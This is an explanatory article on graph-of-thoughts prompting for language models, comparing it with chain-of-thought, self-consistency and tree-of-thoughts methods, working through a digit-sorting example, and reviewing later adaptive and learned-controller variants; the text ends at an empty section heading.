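# Graph-of-thoughts prompting and its reliance on self-calibration

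## What chain-of-thought, tree and graph prompting are

Graph-of-thoughts prompting has a large language model solve a task in pieces and then combine them. A program asks the model for partial answers, scores them, drops the weak ones and has the model merge or repair the rest. Besta, Blach and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Graph of Thoughts* as a generalisation of the earlier chain-of-thought prompting and tree of thoughts. All three methods leave the model's weights unchanged and alter only the prompt and how the output is used. The graph method depends heavily on its scores, and for many tasks nobody has a program that can compute them, so the model has to grade its own work.

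A "thought" in this literature is a piece of text. The survey *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as "a semantic unit of task resolution", meaning the output of one step, which later steps can use. Depending on the task, it may be an equation, a plan for an essay or a sorted stretch of numbers. As a rule of thumb, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a thought should be small enough for the model to produce varied and promising candidates, and big enough for the model to judge whether it helps. A whole book is usually too big to meet the first condition, and a single word fragment is usually too small to meet the second. Calling this text a "thought" does not imply that the model has a mind. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that words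 like "think" anthropomorphize models and tries to avoid them.

### One task, five ways

One example task is to sort the twelve digits 3 7 0 2 7 1 9 3 0 5 7 2. The correct answer is 0 0 1 2 2 3 3 5 7 7 7 9. A current model could easily sort a list this short, but the example is enough to show how the prompting methods work.

With a **direct prompt** (called "input-output prompting" in the literature), the user pastes in the list, asks for it in order and accepts the reply as it is. The reply might be 0 0 1 2 2 3 3 5 7 7 9, which is in order but has the wrong number of sevens. Besta and colleagues found that the models they tried, chiefly GPT-3.5, could not reliably keep the right number of duplicates when lists passed a certain length.

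**Chain-of-thought** prompting makes the model write intermediate steps, in one sequence, before its answer. For the digits, it might first write a tally (two 0s, one 1, two 2s, two 3s, one 5, three 7s, one 9) and then write the list out from the tally. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to do this by placing a few worked examples before the question, eight in most of their arithmetic tests. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and gained nothing. In two control experiments, the model either wrote a row of dots in place of the steps or gave its reasoning only after the answer. Both times it scored about the same as with no reasoning, which suggests that the gain comes from writing the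 steps before the answer.

A chain cannot go back to correct an earlier step, so if the tally wrongly has two 7s, the list will too. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Around 60% of its chains had already failed after the first step, meaning the first three words, such as "4 + 9".

**Self-consistency** is the easiest remedy to set up. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, run the same chain-of-thought prompt many times with some randomness and return the most frequent final answer. They expect correct chains to agree with one another more often than faulty chains do. With 40 chains per question, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. For the twelve digits,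 five chains might produce the correct list three times and two different wrong lists once each, so the vote would return the correct list. On a much longer list, every chain may contain an error. The vote then can't return a correct list, even if each stretch of the list came out right in some chain.

A vote can also pass over a correct answer that is there. In the Game of 24 experiments, a majority vote over 100 chains solved 9% of the games. Picking the best of 100 chains with the help of the known rules would have solved 49%. So in roughly two games out of five the model had written a correct solution and the vote missed it. Part of the reason may be that several differently written equations can be correct, which splits the vote. Wang and colleagues limit their method to questions whose answer comes from a fixed set; two good summaries of the same report will hardly ever match word for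 word. (Besta and colleagues describe self-consistency a little differently, as returning the chain with the best score. The original method needs no score.)

In a **tree of thoughts**, a program asks the model for several candidate next thoughts at each step, has them scored and continues from the better ones. It can return to an earlier point when a line of reasoning fails. On the twelve digits, the program might ask for three attempts at the whole list, keep the one with the fewest errors, ask for three corrected versions of that one, and keep the best again. In the Game of 24, where each thought is one equation, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 label every candidate "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" according to whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24. The program solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games when it kept the five best candidates at each step and 45% when it kept only one,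 compared with 4% for single chains.

However, the branches of a tree never rejoin. Suppose one attempt at the digits gets the low half right and another gets the high half right. The tree can keep either attempt, but it cannot combine their correct halves.

A **graph of thoughts** adds that operation. A graph is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between them. Each thought is a node, and an edge runs from one thought to another when the model received the first as input for writing the second. A thought may have several parents. For the digits, the first step splits the list into 3 7 0 2 7 1 and 9 3 0 5 7 2. The program prompts the model for three sorted versions of each half, scores them and keeps the best of each, such as 0 1 2 3 7 7 and 0 2 3 5 7 9. It then prompts the model three times to merge the two and keeps the best result. If every attempt at the second half omits a digit,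 the program can request that half again without redoing the first. The merge may also go wrong. The method relies on a finding by Besta and colleagues that combining partial results is usually easier for the model than solving a large instance from scratch.

### One call or many

These five procedures differ in what controls the process between steps. In a chain of thought, the model writes all the steps and the answer in a single reply to a single prompt, so nothing outside the model can intervene partway, and a wrong step stays in the context for everything that follows. In a tree or graph of thoughts, an ordinary program calls the model many times. It reads and stores each reply, obtains a score, and selects which thoughts go into the next prompt, so it can leave out discarded ones. The program can also run checks that don't use a model, such as counting the sevens. Self-consistency falls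 in between, because it makes many calls but shares nothing between them until the final vote.

The shape of the reasoning does not strictly determine the number of model calls. The survey by Besta and colleagues describes Algorithm of Thoughts, which includes a tree search written out as text in its worked examples so that the model produces a whole search in one reply. On some problems this does better than schemes that may need hundreds of prompts. But most tree and graph methods do use many calls, which adds time and cost. Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, rebuilt several of these methods and measured both. When the calls ran one after another, sorting a list of 128 numbers took an average of 259 seconds and cost 5 US cents with a graph of thoughts, compared with 452 seconds and about 16 cents with a tree of thoughts. Running independent calls at the same time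 cut the waiting to 30 and 39 seconds respectively but did not change the cost.

Since 2022, models have been trained to write a chain of thought in a single reply, which removes much of the need to prompt for one. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on free-form reasoning, with rewards for correct answers, as the standard setup in recent reasoning models. These models write intermediate steps without worked examples to copy, but their reply is still one long text unless a program divides the task and makes separate calls.

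### Three works with nearly the same name

The framework by Besta, Blach and colleagues is one of three works from 2023 with almost identical names. *Beyond Chain-of-Thought, Effective Graph-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Yao, Li and Zhao, 2023) describes a method that fine-tunes the model's weights instead of prompting it. The method extracts a graph of linked phrases from the input text and trains a modified T5 model with an extra component for reading that graph. *Boosting Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models through a New Framework* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses prompting, but builds its graph backwards from the goal towards the known conditions. A step passes only if the model approves it in all of several repeated checks.

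### Outputs with parts

Sorting is a small case of structured generation, which means producing an output with parts that must satisfy explicit constraints. The numbers in a sorted list must be in order, with none missing or added. Plans are also structured outputs. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a robot has to bring a user something to eat that isn't a fruit, and the model answers with five commands: find the energy bar, pick it up, find the user, put the bar down, finish. A third case is a data record for a machine to read. In an example from the survey by Besta, Memedi and colleagues, a user asks for music to be added to a video and then for a web page about it. The model returns two entries in JSON, a common data format, and a field in the second entry marks it as dependent on the first.

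One wrong part can spoil such an output because the other parts rely on it. Without the command to pick up the bar, the robot reaches the user with nothing to hand over, though four of the five commands are correct. If the first JSON entry gives its result the wrong label, the web page points to a video that does not exist. The list is a milder case, but partial credit can still mislead. Besta and colleagues measure the error in a sorted list by adding the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order to the differences between each digit's count in the input and in the output. The reply with a missing 7 has an error of 1, which amounts to a score of 11 out of 12, but it is still wrong for anyone who needed the sorted list.

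This gets worse quickly as length increases. If a model handles each of *n* parts correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets them all right with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 128, that is about 0.28. Real errors are not independent, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows why checking short pieces before joining them is appealing.

Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format reduces accuracy. Schulhoff and colleagues cite one study that found models performed worse on some tasks when they had to structure their output, and a reply that pointed out flaws in the study and found that structure may even help.

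### Self-calibration and calibration

A short program can check a list of digits but cannot easily check whether a merged contract has kept everything that mattered, so the obvious substitute is to ask the model. In self-calibration, as Schulhoff and colleagues define it, the user prompts the model to answer a question, then builds a new prompt that contains the question, the model's answer and an instruction asking whether the answer is correct. The reply gauges the model's confidence and helps the user decide whether to accept or revise the answer. Schulhoff and colleagues trace the technique to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic in which models proposed answers and then estimated the probability that those answers were correct. Self-calibration is one of several ways to get a confidence figure from a model.

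The name "self-calibration" is unfortunate, because the process does not ensure that a model's confidence figures are calibrated in the statistical sense. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Suppose a model sorts 100 short lists and then reports 90% confidence in each answer, but only 60 are right. The model has performed self-calibration, but its confidence is poorly calibrated. If it instead reports 90% for the 60 correct lists and 80% for the 40 wrong ones, calibration is still poor, since its confidence averages 86%, but a program that keeps the highest-scoring candidate would choose well. This ability to rank right answers above wrong ones is called discrimination, and writers often confuse it with calibration. Wang and colleagues, for instance, found that PaLM assigned nearly the same probability to all its solutions after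 adjusting for length. They concluded that the model was "not well calibrated", though they were describing its inability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

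## How a graph of thoughts is built and run

Besta and colleagues define a graph of thoughts by four components, written (*G*, *𝒯*, *ℰ*, *ℛ*). *G* is the graph of thoughts produced so far, *𝒯* is the set of transformations that can change it, *ℰ* is an evaluator that scores thoughts, and *ℛ* is a ranking function that picks the best ones. Self-calibration, if used, happens only in *ℰ*, so a user can replace the model's scores for its own thoughts with a program checker without changing the other three components.

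### The formal model

The graph is *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of nodes (the thoughts) and *E* is the set of directed edges between them. The edges record what went into each prompt, but not whether the model used it. Nodes can also belong to classes. In a writing task, for example, some nodes might hold plans for paragraphs and others the paragraphs themselves.

A transformation takes the current graph and the model and returns a new graph, with nodes *V′* = (*V* ∪ *V⁺*) \ *V⁻* and edges *E′* = (*E* ∪ *E⁺*) \ *E⁻*. Here *V⁺* and *E⁺* are the nodes and edges the transformation adds, and *V⁻* and *E⁻* are those it removes. Normally nothing is removed, though a user may delete unpromising thoughts to save space.

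The generation operation creates *k* new thoughts from one existing thought *v*, adding each as a node with an edge from *v*. This extends a chain when *k* = 1 and creates branches in a tree when *k* is larger. Every new node has exactly one parent, however often a program repeats the operation.

Aggregation merges *k* existing thoughts into one by adding a single node and *k* edges, one from each original thought. A chain or tree cannot contain such a node.

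Refinement rewrites a thought in place. It adds no node, only an edge (*v*, *v*) from the thought back to itself. This describes a repair slightly awkwardly, because the old and new versions share a node and the graph cannot show what changed. It also doesn't match the sorting run that Besta and colleagues print in full, where the program requests ten repaired versions of one list, scores each and keeps the best. In formal terms, that is generation with *k* = 10. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (Riesen and von Niederhäusern, 2026) avoids the difficulty by ruling out loops.

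The evaluator is a function *ℰ*(*v*, *G*, *p_θ*), where *v* is the thought to score, *G* is the whole graph and *p_θ* is the language model. It takes the graph because a score may be relative to other thoughts, and the model because the model may produce the score. Scoring a sorting task needs neither, since a short program can compare the output with the input. The ranking function *ℛ*(*G*, *p_θ*, *h*) returns *h* thoughts, usually those with the highest scores. Keeping the top *h* uses only the order of the scores, so it depends on the scorer's discrimination, which is its ability to score better thoughts higher. A rule such as "accept anything above 0.9" would also depend on calibration.

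### The program around the model

Four modules build and run the graph. The prompter writes each prompt and inserts the thoughts that the step needs. The parser extracts the useful part of the model's reply, such as a list of digits from a message that also contains an explanation. The scoring module checks the extracted thought and scores it with the help of a program, a model or a person. The controller coordinates the other modules by selecting the next operation and the thoughts to apply it to, and it ends the process.

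One repair in the printed sorting run shows why the parser and scorer have to be separate. The model returned a list with four errors, along with a note that the list was in order and contained the same elements as the input. The parser discards the note before the scorer counts the digits in the list.

The controller works with two structures, the graph of operations and the graph reasoning state. The graph of operations is a plan that the user writes before the run. It lists the steps and their order, for example "generate five candidates, score them, keep one". The graph reasoning state records the thoughts produced so far, their scores, whether they passed validation, and which operations have finished. In the example, it would contain the five candidates and their scores.

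Later frameworks distinguish more sharply between the graph of operations and the graph of thoughts. Fricke and colleagues call these the execution graph and the reasoning graph. The execution graph covers completed, current and planned operations, while the reasoning graph covers only thoughts that already exist. In Riesen and von Niederhäusern's framework, every thought except the initial input stores a reference to the operation that created it. They also require the plan to have exactly one starting operation and one final operation, so that one input leads to one answer. Besta and colleagues fix the plan in advance, though some newer systems can change it during a run.

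### Sorting 64 digits

The sorting plan imitates merge sort, a standard algorithm that sorts short pieces of a list and then repeatedly merges them. In the published set-ups, 32 digits become two parts and 128 digits become eight, so each part has 16 digits. Sixty-four digits then make four parts. With the numbers of attempts from the printed 32-digit plan, the run goes as follows:

1. The model splits the list into four parts of 16 digits. This takes one call.
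2. The program requests five sorted versions of each part (20 calls), scores them and keeps the best version of each.
3. The model merges part 1 with part 2, and part 3 with part 4. The program requests ten versions of each merge (20 calls) and keeps the best of each, which leaves two lists of 32.
4. The model merges these two lists ten times (10 calls), and the program keeps the best result.
5. The model tries ten times to repair that result (10 calls), and the program keeps the best repair.

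The total is 61 calls. The final answer is built from nine of the replies (the split, four sorted parts, two merges, the last merge and one repair), and the program drops the other 52. The plan scores every sort, merge and repair, but not the split. If the model loses a digit while splitting, it may recover that digit in the repair step, because the repair prompt includes the original unsorted list.

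The program scores each list by the error measure described earlier, *X* + *Y*, where *X* is the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order and *Y* is how much the count of each digit differs between input and output, added up over all digits. Suppose the input is 3 7 0 2 7 1 and the model returns 0 2 1 3 7 9. One neighbouring pair is out of order (2 before 1), so *X* = 1. The output has one 7 too few and one 9 too many, so *Y* = 2 and the error is 3. The corresponding positive score, which cannot fall below zero, is 6 − 3 = 3.

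An error of zero means the list is exactly right, with no neighbouring pair out of order and every digit occurring the correct number of times. An error above zero is at best a rough guide to how wrong the list is. The output 3 7 7 0 1 2 has every digit in the wrong position, but its error is only 1 because one neighbouring pair is out of order and no digit is missing. Replacing a right digit with a wrong one adds 2 to the error, while leaving the digit out adds only 1.

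If the model pasted one correctly sorted list after another instead of merging them, the error would be at most 1, because only the pair at the join could be out of order. That would score better than a real merge that lost two digits, so the candidate with the lowest error may be a poor starting point for the next step.

The printed 32-digit run shows how much the plan depends on scoring. For each half, one of the five sorted versions was correct and the other four were each missing one digit. The program kept the correct versions. The model then tried ten times to merge them and failed every time. The two best merges had an error of 1, the same as pasting the halves together would have given. Of the ten attempts to repair the better list, eight made it worse, one left the error at 1, and one was correct. The correct repair came with an explanation that listed eleven missing digits when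 only one was missing. One run can't establish how often any of this happens, but here a program that picked a repair at random would have had a one-in-ten chance of returning the right list.

A plan also has to be correct as an algorithm. To find the numbers that two sets have in common, Besta and colleagues use a similar plan that cuts only one set, compares each piece with the whole of the other set, and joins the results. A natural alternative is to cut both sets in half and compare only first half with first half and second half with second half, but this would miss any number in the first half of one set and the second half of the other. A person who understood the problem had to work that out before the model wrote anything.

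### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for graphs, based on two quantities. Latency is the number of steps from the starting thought to the final one. Volume is the number of earlier thoughts that have a path to the final thought. They assume that every thought takes the same time to generate and give each scheme the same total number of thoughts, *N*.

In a single chain, the last thought follows all the others and can draw on them, so latency and volume are both about *N*. Self-consistency divides the thoughts among *k* separate chains of about *N*/*k* thoughts each, and the final thought in each chain can draw only on that chain. In a tree where every thought has *k* successors, the number of thoughts multiplies by *k* at each level, so *N* thoughts need only about log_*k* *N* levels. But a thought at the end of a branch can draw only on the roughly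 log_*k* *N* thoughts above it on that branch.

The graph consists of a tree that branches out, with its ends joined to a mirror-image tree that merges everything back into one thought. The path through both trees is about twice as long as the path through one, so latency still grows only with log_*k* *N*. Because every branch leads into the final thought, that thought has a volume of about *N*. The last two columns of the table give the results for 62 thoughts and *k* = 2, where the graph consists of two joined 31-thought trees.

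| Scheme | Latency | Volume | Latency, 62 thoughts | Volume, 62 thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | *N* | *N* | 61 | 61 |
| Self-consistency | *N*/*k* | *N*/*k* | about 31 | about 31 |
| Tree of thoughts | log_*k* *N* | log_*k* *N* | 5 | 5 |
| Graph of thoughts | log_*k* *N* | *N* | 9 | 61 |

The arithmetic is right for a graph that keeps every thought, but the sorting plan discards most of them. The 32-digit run produced 32 thoughts: two unsorted halves, ten sorted halves, ten merges and ten repairs. Only the two unsorted halves, the two chosen sorted halves and the chosen merge have a path to the final list. The volume was therefore 5 rather than 31, about what a tree of that size would give. The figure of 31 comes from counting operations in the plan, where every operation leads to the last one. The discarded candidates affected which thought survived, but none of their text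 reached a later prompt.

Volume is also only an upper limit on influence. Fricke and colleagues define the edges of their reasoning graph as showing which thoughts "may have influenced" which others. A model that merges four contracts receives all four, so all four count towards the volume, even if one of them has no effect on the merged text. To find out whether a contract had an effect, someone would have to change or remove it and run the merge again.

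A large volume can also be a disadvantage. A single chain has the largest volume in the table, which is also why one wrong step can spoil everything after it. In sorting, the final list should depend only on the correct partial lists, and discarding bad candidates achieves this by reducing the volume.

Latency has a similar problem because it is measured in steps, not seconds. One step in a chain may be a few words in the middle of a reply, while one step in a graph may be ten separate calls. The derivation also leaves out the compute used for scoring. For merged contracts, Besta and colleagues have the model give every candidate two scores, querying it three times for each score, which can easily take more compute than writing the candidate.

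### Four ingredients

Compared with a single chain, the sorting plan adds four things:

- Each subtask gets a fresh context, meaning a new prompt with only the material that the subtask needs.
- The model writes several candidates at each step.
- A scorer selects among the candidates.
- The model merges partial results.

The next table shows which of these each scheme has on the sorting task. The tree entry is for the version Fricke and colleagues describe, which never splits the list.

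| Scheme | Fresh context per subtask | Several candidates | Selection | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | no | no | no | no |
| Self-consistency | no | yes | by vote | no |
| Tree of thoughts | no | yes | by score | no |
| Graph of thoughts | yes | yes | by score | yes |

If the graph beats a single chain, any of the four could be the reason, or the graph may simply have used more calls. Besta and colleagues name the extra candidates as one reason for the graph's better results. They also tested self-consistency but left it out of their plots, saying it brought no relevant insights. It would have been one of the most useful comparisons for identifying the cause, since it adds candidates and a form of selection without splitting or merging anything. A comparison with the tree narrows down the possible causes further, but doesn't separate the effect of fresh contexts from that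 of merging.

Some of the ingredients also work only in combination, so it may not be possible to give a single figure for how much each contributes. Suppose the model sorts a half correctly one time in five, a rate estimated from just ten attempts in the printed run. With one attempt per half, both halves are right 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). With five attempts per half and an exact checker, each half is right with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and both are right about 45% of the time. With five attempts and a random choice among them, both are right only 4% of the time. The improvement therefore requires both multiple candidates and a scorer that can recognise the good ones. The same pattern holds for any success rate between zero and one.

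Separate evidence indicates that smaller subtasks help. Riesen and von Niederhäusern prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 times at each of many task sizes. For all the main operations in their five tasks, including sorting and counting, the success rate fell as the input grew. They later had two newer models add up lists of as many as 48 single-digit numbers. These models stayed accurate on longer lists, but they also got worse beyond a certain length. The tests used single prompts, with no selection or merging, so the decline must come from the size of the input. Splitting a task should therefore make each piece easier, as long as the pieces are small enough to make a difference for the model being used.

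It is less clear that each piece needs its own call. In their prompt for counting country names, Besta and colleagues already decompose the task within a single reply by having the model divide the passage into four paragraphs, count the names in each and add up the results. Comparing this prompt with four separate calls that each generate one candidate, with a program adding the counts, would show what the fresh contexts contribute. Separate calls use more tokens because each must repeat the instructions and worked examples. When Besta and colleagues cut the text into more passages, this repetition became a significant overhead, so they shortened the examples.

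Merging can help or hurt, depending on the task. In the printed run for set intersection, merging meant appending one short list to another, and the model did it correctly all ten times. It failed all ten times when merging two sorted lists. Fricke and colleagues measured an average of 12.7 mistakes when sorting 128 digits with the graph. By the same formula, eight correctly sorted parts pasted end to end without merging would have at most 7 mistakes. The pasted list would still be unsorted, but the comparison suggests that the merges added errors of their own, unless many of the parts were already wrong. A few lines of ordinary code could merge the lists without error, and running the plan with each kind of merge would measure how many errors the model's merges add.

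Fricke and colleagues also suggest that one scheme may beat another only because its designers happened to choose better settings, such as the number of candidates. They tuned both schemes for sorting without letting the cost rise. Tuning reduced the tree's mistakes from 18.4 to 18.2 and the graph's from 12.7 to 12.1, so lucky settings probably don't explain the difference on this task, though the result doesn't show which ingredient does.

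### When a workflow is a graph in more than name

Almost any program that calls a model several times can be drawn as a graph afterwards. Macedo (2026), in *What makes prompts a graph*, proposes four conditions for deciding when the word means something. He argues that each is necessary and that together they are sufficient:

- **Explicit structure.** The units that contain prompts are nodes and their dependencies are edges, and someone can list them all without running the system.
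- **Separation.** An engineer can change the structure without rewriting the prompts, and change the prompts without altering the structure.
- **Execution.** The software uses the graph itself to determine what runs next.
- **Artifact status.** The graph exists outside any single run, in a form that some other tool can read, such as a visualizer or an optimizer.

Two model calls joined inside an ordinary function fail the first condition because nothing lists them as nodes. A diagram in a slide deck fails the third. Macedo also excludes the subagents of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A user can write the subagents in advance, but the main model decides during the run which to call and when, so no graph exists beforehand. LangGraph, a framework where developers define the nodes and edges in code, meets all four conditions.

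Macedo concludes that graph of thoughts does not qualify as a prompt graph. He grants that it arguably has explicit structure and execution, but argues that it lacks separation because its nodes are thoughts the model wrote rather than prompts an engineer wrote, so its structure and content can't vary independently.

Macedo's argument is right about the record of thoughts but much less convincing about the plan, which is the graph of operations. In the official code, which the ETH Zurich group SPCL publishes, the user gives the controller the plan, the prompter and the parser as separate objects. SPCL's two sorting examples, one chain-like and one a full graph of thoughts, use the same prompter and parser with different plans. The plan exists before the run, its nodes are operations that a person chose, and the controller executes it. By Macedo's own conditions, the plan looks much more like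 a prompt graph than the thoughts it produces do.

The prompts are not completely separate from the plan, however. The starting data in each example includes a label for the method, "cot" or "got", and the graph version also includes a phase number. The split prompt for 32 digits specifies two lists of 16, so switching to four lists of eight would mean changing the wording as well as the plan. On a strict reading, this fails the separation condition after all, though for a more mundane reason than the one Macedo gives.

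Macedo classified the systems alone, and nobody has yet checked whether a second person would classify them the same way. He also says that meeting the conditions doesn't make a system good. A graph with three nodes, which retrieves a document, writes an answer and verifies it, qualifies as fully as an elaborate one. He considers it an open empirical question how much of a system's quality comes from its structure and how much from the wording of its prompts.

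## Who decides the shape of the graph

In the 2023 framework, a person has to write a graph of operations for each kind of task before the model writes anything. A graph for sorting 32 digits doesn't fit 128 digits, and neither graph works for merging contracts. Fricke and colleagues compare 15 prompting schemes by how much of the structure the user must define. They class only graph of thoughts as fully manual, three schemes as fully automatic, and the rest as in between.

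The hand-written material matters a good deal. In *Learn to Think*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o solved 72% of Game of 24 puzzles with a graph of thoughts, but only 48% after they removed the task-specific parts of the prompts. About a third of the graph's successes had therefore depended on what a person knew about the puzzle. On 4×4 Sudoku, the success rate dropped from 72% to 38%, though the test had only 13 puzzles. Even without the task-specific parts, the graph did better on the Game of 24 than a chain of thought with worked examples, which solved 30%.

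Newer systems leave some or all decisions about the graph's shape to the model, to a small controller trained for the purpose, or to a training process that gets the model to write its reasoning as a graph.

### The model extends the graph as it goes

*Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (Pandey, Ghukasyan and colleagues, 2025) starts with only the question. A program prompts the model for a first layer of thoughts, at most three in the paper's tests, and a short strategy for that layer. The model then classifies each thought as simple or complex and answers the simple ones directly. For a complex thought, the program runs the whole procedure again on that thought alone, and the nested graph's final answer becomes the thought's answer. Once every thought in the layer has an answer, the model writes the next layer and the edges connecting it to earlier thoughts. The run ends when the model marks a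 thought as final or when the graph reaches its maximum number of layers, which was three in the tests.

In one of their examples, the model had to work out how far away a quasar is if its light drops off sharply at wavelengths below 790 nanometres. The model wrote three thoughts and expanded one of them, about flux and distance, into a nested graph. It then wrote a single thought to combine the three answers, expanded that as well, and gave the correct distance of 8 gigaparsecs. The final answer justifies this distance only by appealing to the typical distances of similar quasars and shows no calculation, so readers can't tell from the graph's shape where the number came from.

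The results depend heavily on how the test was set up. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 39.4% to 57.6% and GPT-4o mini's from 37.4% to 49.5% when the answer options were shuffled. The "46.2% improvement" in the abstract is GPT-4o's 18-point gain expressed in relative terms. In the standard order, where the first option is always correct, GPT-4o mini's accuracy went from 54.6% to 55.1%, a difference of one question. The shuffled test is the better guide because a preference for the first option can't raise a model's score.

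On questions that require looking things up, the gain depends on how the answers are scored. On HybridQA, which combines tables and text from Wikipedia, the score under exact matching with the reference answer fell from 55% with a direct prompt to 45% with the adaptive graph. When GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference, the score rose from 68% to 84%. Much of the difference between the two scoring methods may come from harmless mismatches, such as a date in another format. But GPT-4o mini had also written the answers, so some of the gain could come from lenient grading.

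Pandey and colleagues compare their adaptive graph with a direct prompt, a chain of thought and an earlier iterative method of their own. They don't compare it with a fixed graph that uses the same number of calls, so they haven't measured the benefit of letting the model choose the shape. On small crosswords, the iterative method got 11.0% of words right and the adaptive graph got 11.1%. They concede that any sufficiently persistent framework might do as well on that task.

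The model decides both what needs more work and when the work is done, which is the weak point. If it classifies a hard thought as simple, the program never breaks that thought down. Pandey and colleagues also warn of feedback loops in which the model takes in its own earlier mistakes and amplifies them.

Fricke and colleagues' Framework of Thoughts is software for running schemes like this one, and it lets the developer decide whether code or a model chooses the next operation. Its execution graph can change during a run, because each operation receives the graph along with some thoughts, and can return an altered graph along with new thoughts. For instance, an operation that splits a question into four parts could add four operations to answer them. Operations can't edit the reasoning graph in this way, and it only grows as they finish.

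Because several operations may run at once, the software restricts what each can change. An operation can't alter anything that has already run, and it can add or remove later operations only if every path to them goes through it. Without this rule, two operations could rewrite the same part of the plan, and the result would depend on which finished first.

Parallel calls and stored results together made the tested schemes 10.7 times faster on average. The largest gain was for a tree of thoughts on the Game of 24, where the average time fell from 782 to 22 seconds and the cost from 29.6 to 16.1 cents. For merging contracts with a graph of thoughts, the time fell from 145 to 31 seconds and the cost from 6.9 to 5.9 cents. Stored results saved nothing on sorting. These savings have little to do with changing the graph, since a fixed plan also benefits from parallel calls and stored results.

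Tuning the settings and prompts improved scores only slightly. The tree solved 66 games out of 100 instead of 63, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the score for merged contracts rose from 8.4 to 8.8 out of 10. The gain for sorting was also small, but the new settings moved effort from sorting to merging, the step that failed ten times out of ten in the printed run. The tuning program cut the attempts at each short sort from five to two, raised the attempts at each merge from ten to thirteen, and added a second round of repair. It had only 50 lists to learn from, so this shift is a hint at most.

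Fricke and colleagues tested one manual scheme and two partly automatic ones. Their experiments therefore show that the software is fast, but not whether a graph that changes shape gives better answers.

Zhang, Yuan and Yao (2024), in *On the Diagram of Thought*, remove most of the controlling program. A single model writes the whole graph in one reply, switching between the roles of proposer, critic and summarizer. Between passages of prose, it writes short records that create a numbered node, draw an edge from an earlier node, or mark a proposal as validated or invalidated. The input is a problem statement, but the model first needs fine-tuning on examples in this format. A validator blocks malformed records and ensures that node numbers always increase and every edge starts from an existing node, which rules out loops. The model decides everything else, including whether to repair a rejected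 proposal, try another approach or finish.

Zhang and colleagues also give the scheme a mathematical meaning. In the simplest version, each proposal stands for the set of situations in which it is true, and the summary is the intersection of the sets that the summarizer selects. If one proposal says that a positive whole number is below 10 and another says that it is even, the summary leaves 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the critic approves a false proposal, the intersection may exclude the right answer, and the rules make approval permanent. Zhang and colleagues call their assumptions normative, meaning that the assumptions describe how an ideal system should behave. The contributions they list are a design and a formal analysis, which don't establish how accurate models are when they write in this format.

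### A controller chooses

In Riesen and von Niederhäusern's Reinforced Graph of Thoughts, a small neural network chooses the operations rather than the language model. A person first supplies a set of operations for the task, such as "split", "sum" and "merge", with their prompts and scoring rules. The network then builds the plan one layer at a time. At each step it can add a layer of one operation, remove the last layer or stop. It receives the size of the task, the depth and width of the graph, the operations and actions so far, and whether the last scored operation succeeded, but not the text of any thought.

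The network learned by trial and error over 262,144 steps, which would have been expensive with a real language model. Riesen and von Niederhäusern therefore replaced the model with a simulation that used their measured success rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo as probabilities. If the model had added up lists of a given length correctly 60 times out of 100, a simulated attempt at that length would succeed with probability 0.6. The controller gained 100 points for a correct final result and lost at least 20 for a wrong one. It also gained 15 points for removing a layer that had just failed its check.

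On task sizes from its training range, the controller solved 94% of instances, averaged over five tasks. Across all the sizes tested, it solved 75%. That 75% includes the training sizes, so the rate outside the training range must be lower. If half the sizes lay outside, for example, the rate there would be about 56%. The controllers did use more operations as tasks grew, even beyond their training sizes, as the method is meant to make them do.

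Both success rates come from the simulated model, and the simulation treats every attempt as independent. A real model may get the same list wrong in the same way five times in a row, and extra attempts would then help less than they did in the controller's training. The method also relies on a person to make many of the design decisions. For set intersection, a person had already decided that the "split" operation would cut only one of the two sets. Training also requires a way to check whether the final result is right. For merged documents, Riesen and von Niederhäusern used ROUGE, which measures word overlap between texts. They counted a merge as valid if it scored above 0.6, so a merged contract could pass even if it omitted an important "not".

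Learn to Think, by Gao and colleagues, divides the decisions between the language model and a controller. The model first uses the task description to write a format for its thoughts and criteria for grading them. It then gives each open thought one of four labels: stop here, continue, output as the result, or go back to the parent. The controller is a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input. It sets how many new thoughts to request and how much randomness to allow. Every new thought has exactly one parent, so the result is a tree that allows backtracking but can't merge branches.

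The method solved 80.4% of the Game of 24 puzzles with the controller and 77.5% without it. The controller also reduced the average number of thoughts from 47 to 36. On 5×5 Sudoku, accuracy was about the same with the controller (89.2%) as without it (89.5%). Most of the advantage over older schemes must therefore come from the model's own labels and criteria, while the controller mainly reduces the number of model calls.

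The two controllers learn from very different rewards. During training, Gao and colleagues give theirs 100 points whenever a thought counts as a final result, and otherwise a grade from 0 to 10 from the language model. As they describe it, the 100 points don't depend on whether the result is correct. The controller therefore learns to reach an answer that the model accepts as final, and any flaw in the model's judgement affects what the controller learns. Riesen and von Niederhäusern avoid this by checking results against correct answers, which limits them to tasks where those answers are available.

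### Training the model to write a graph

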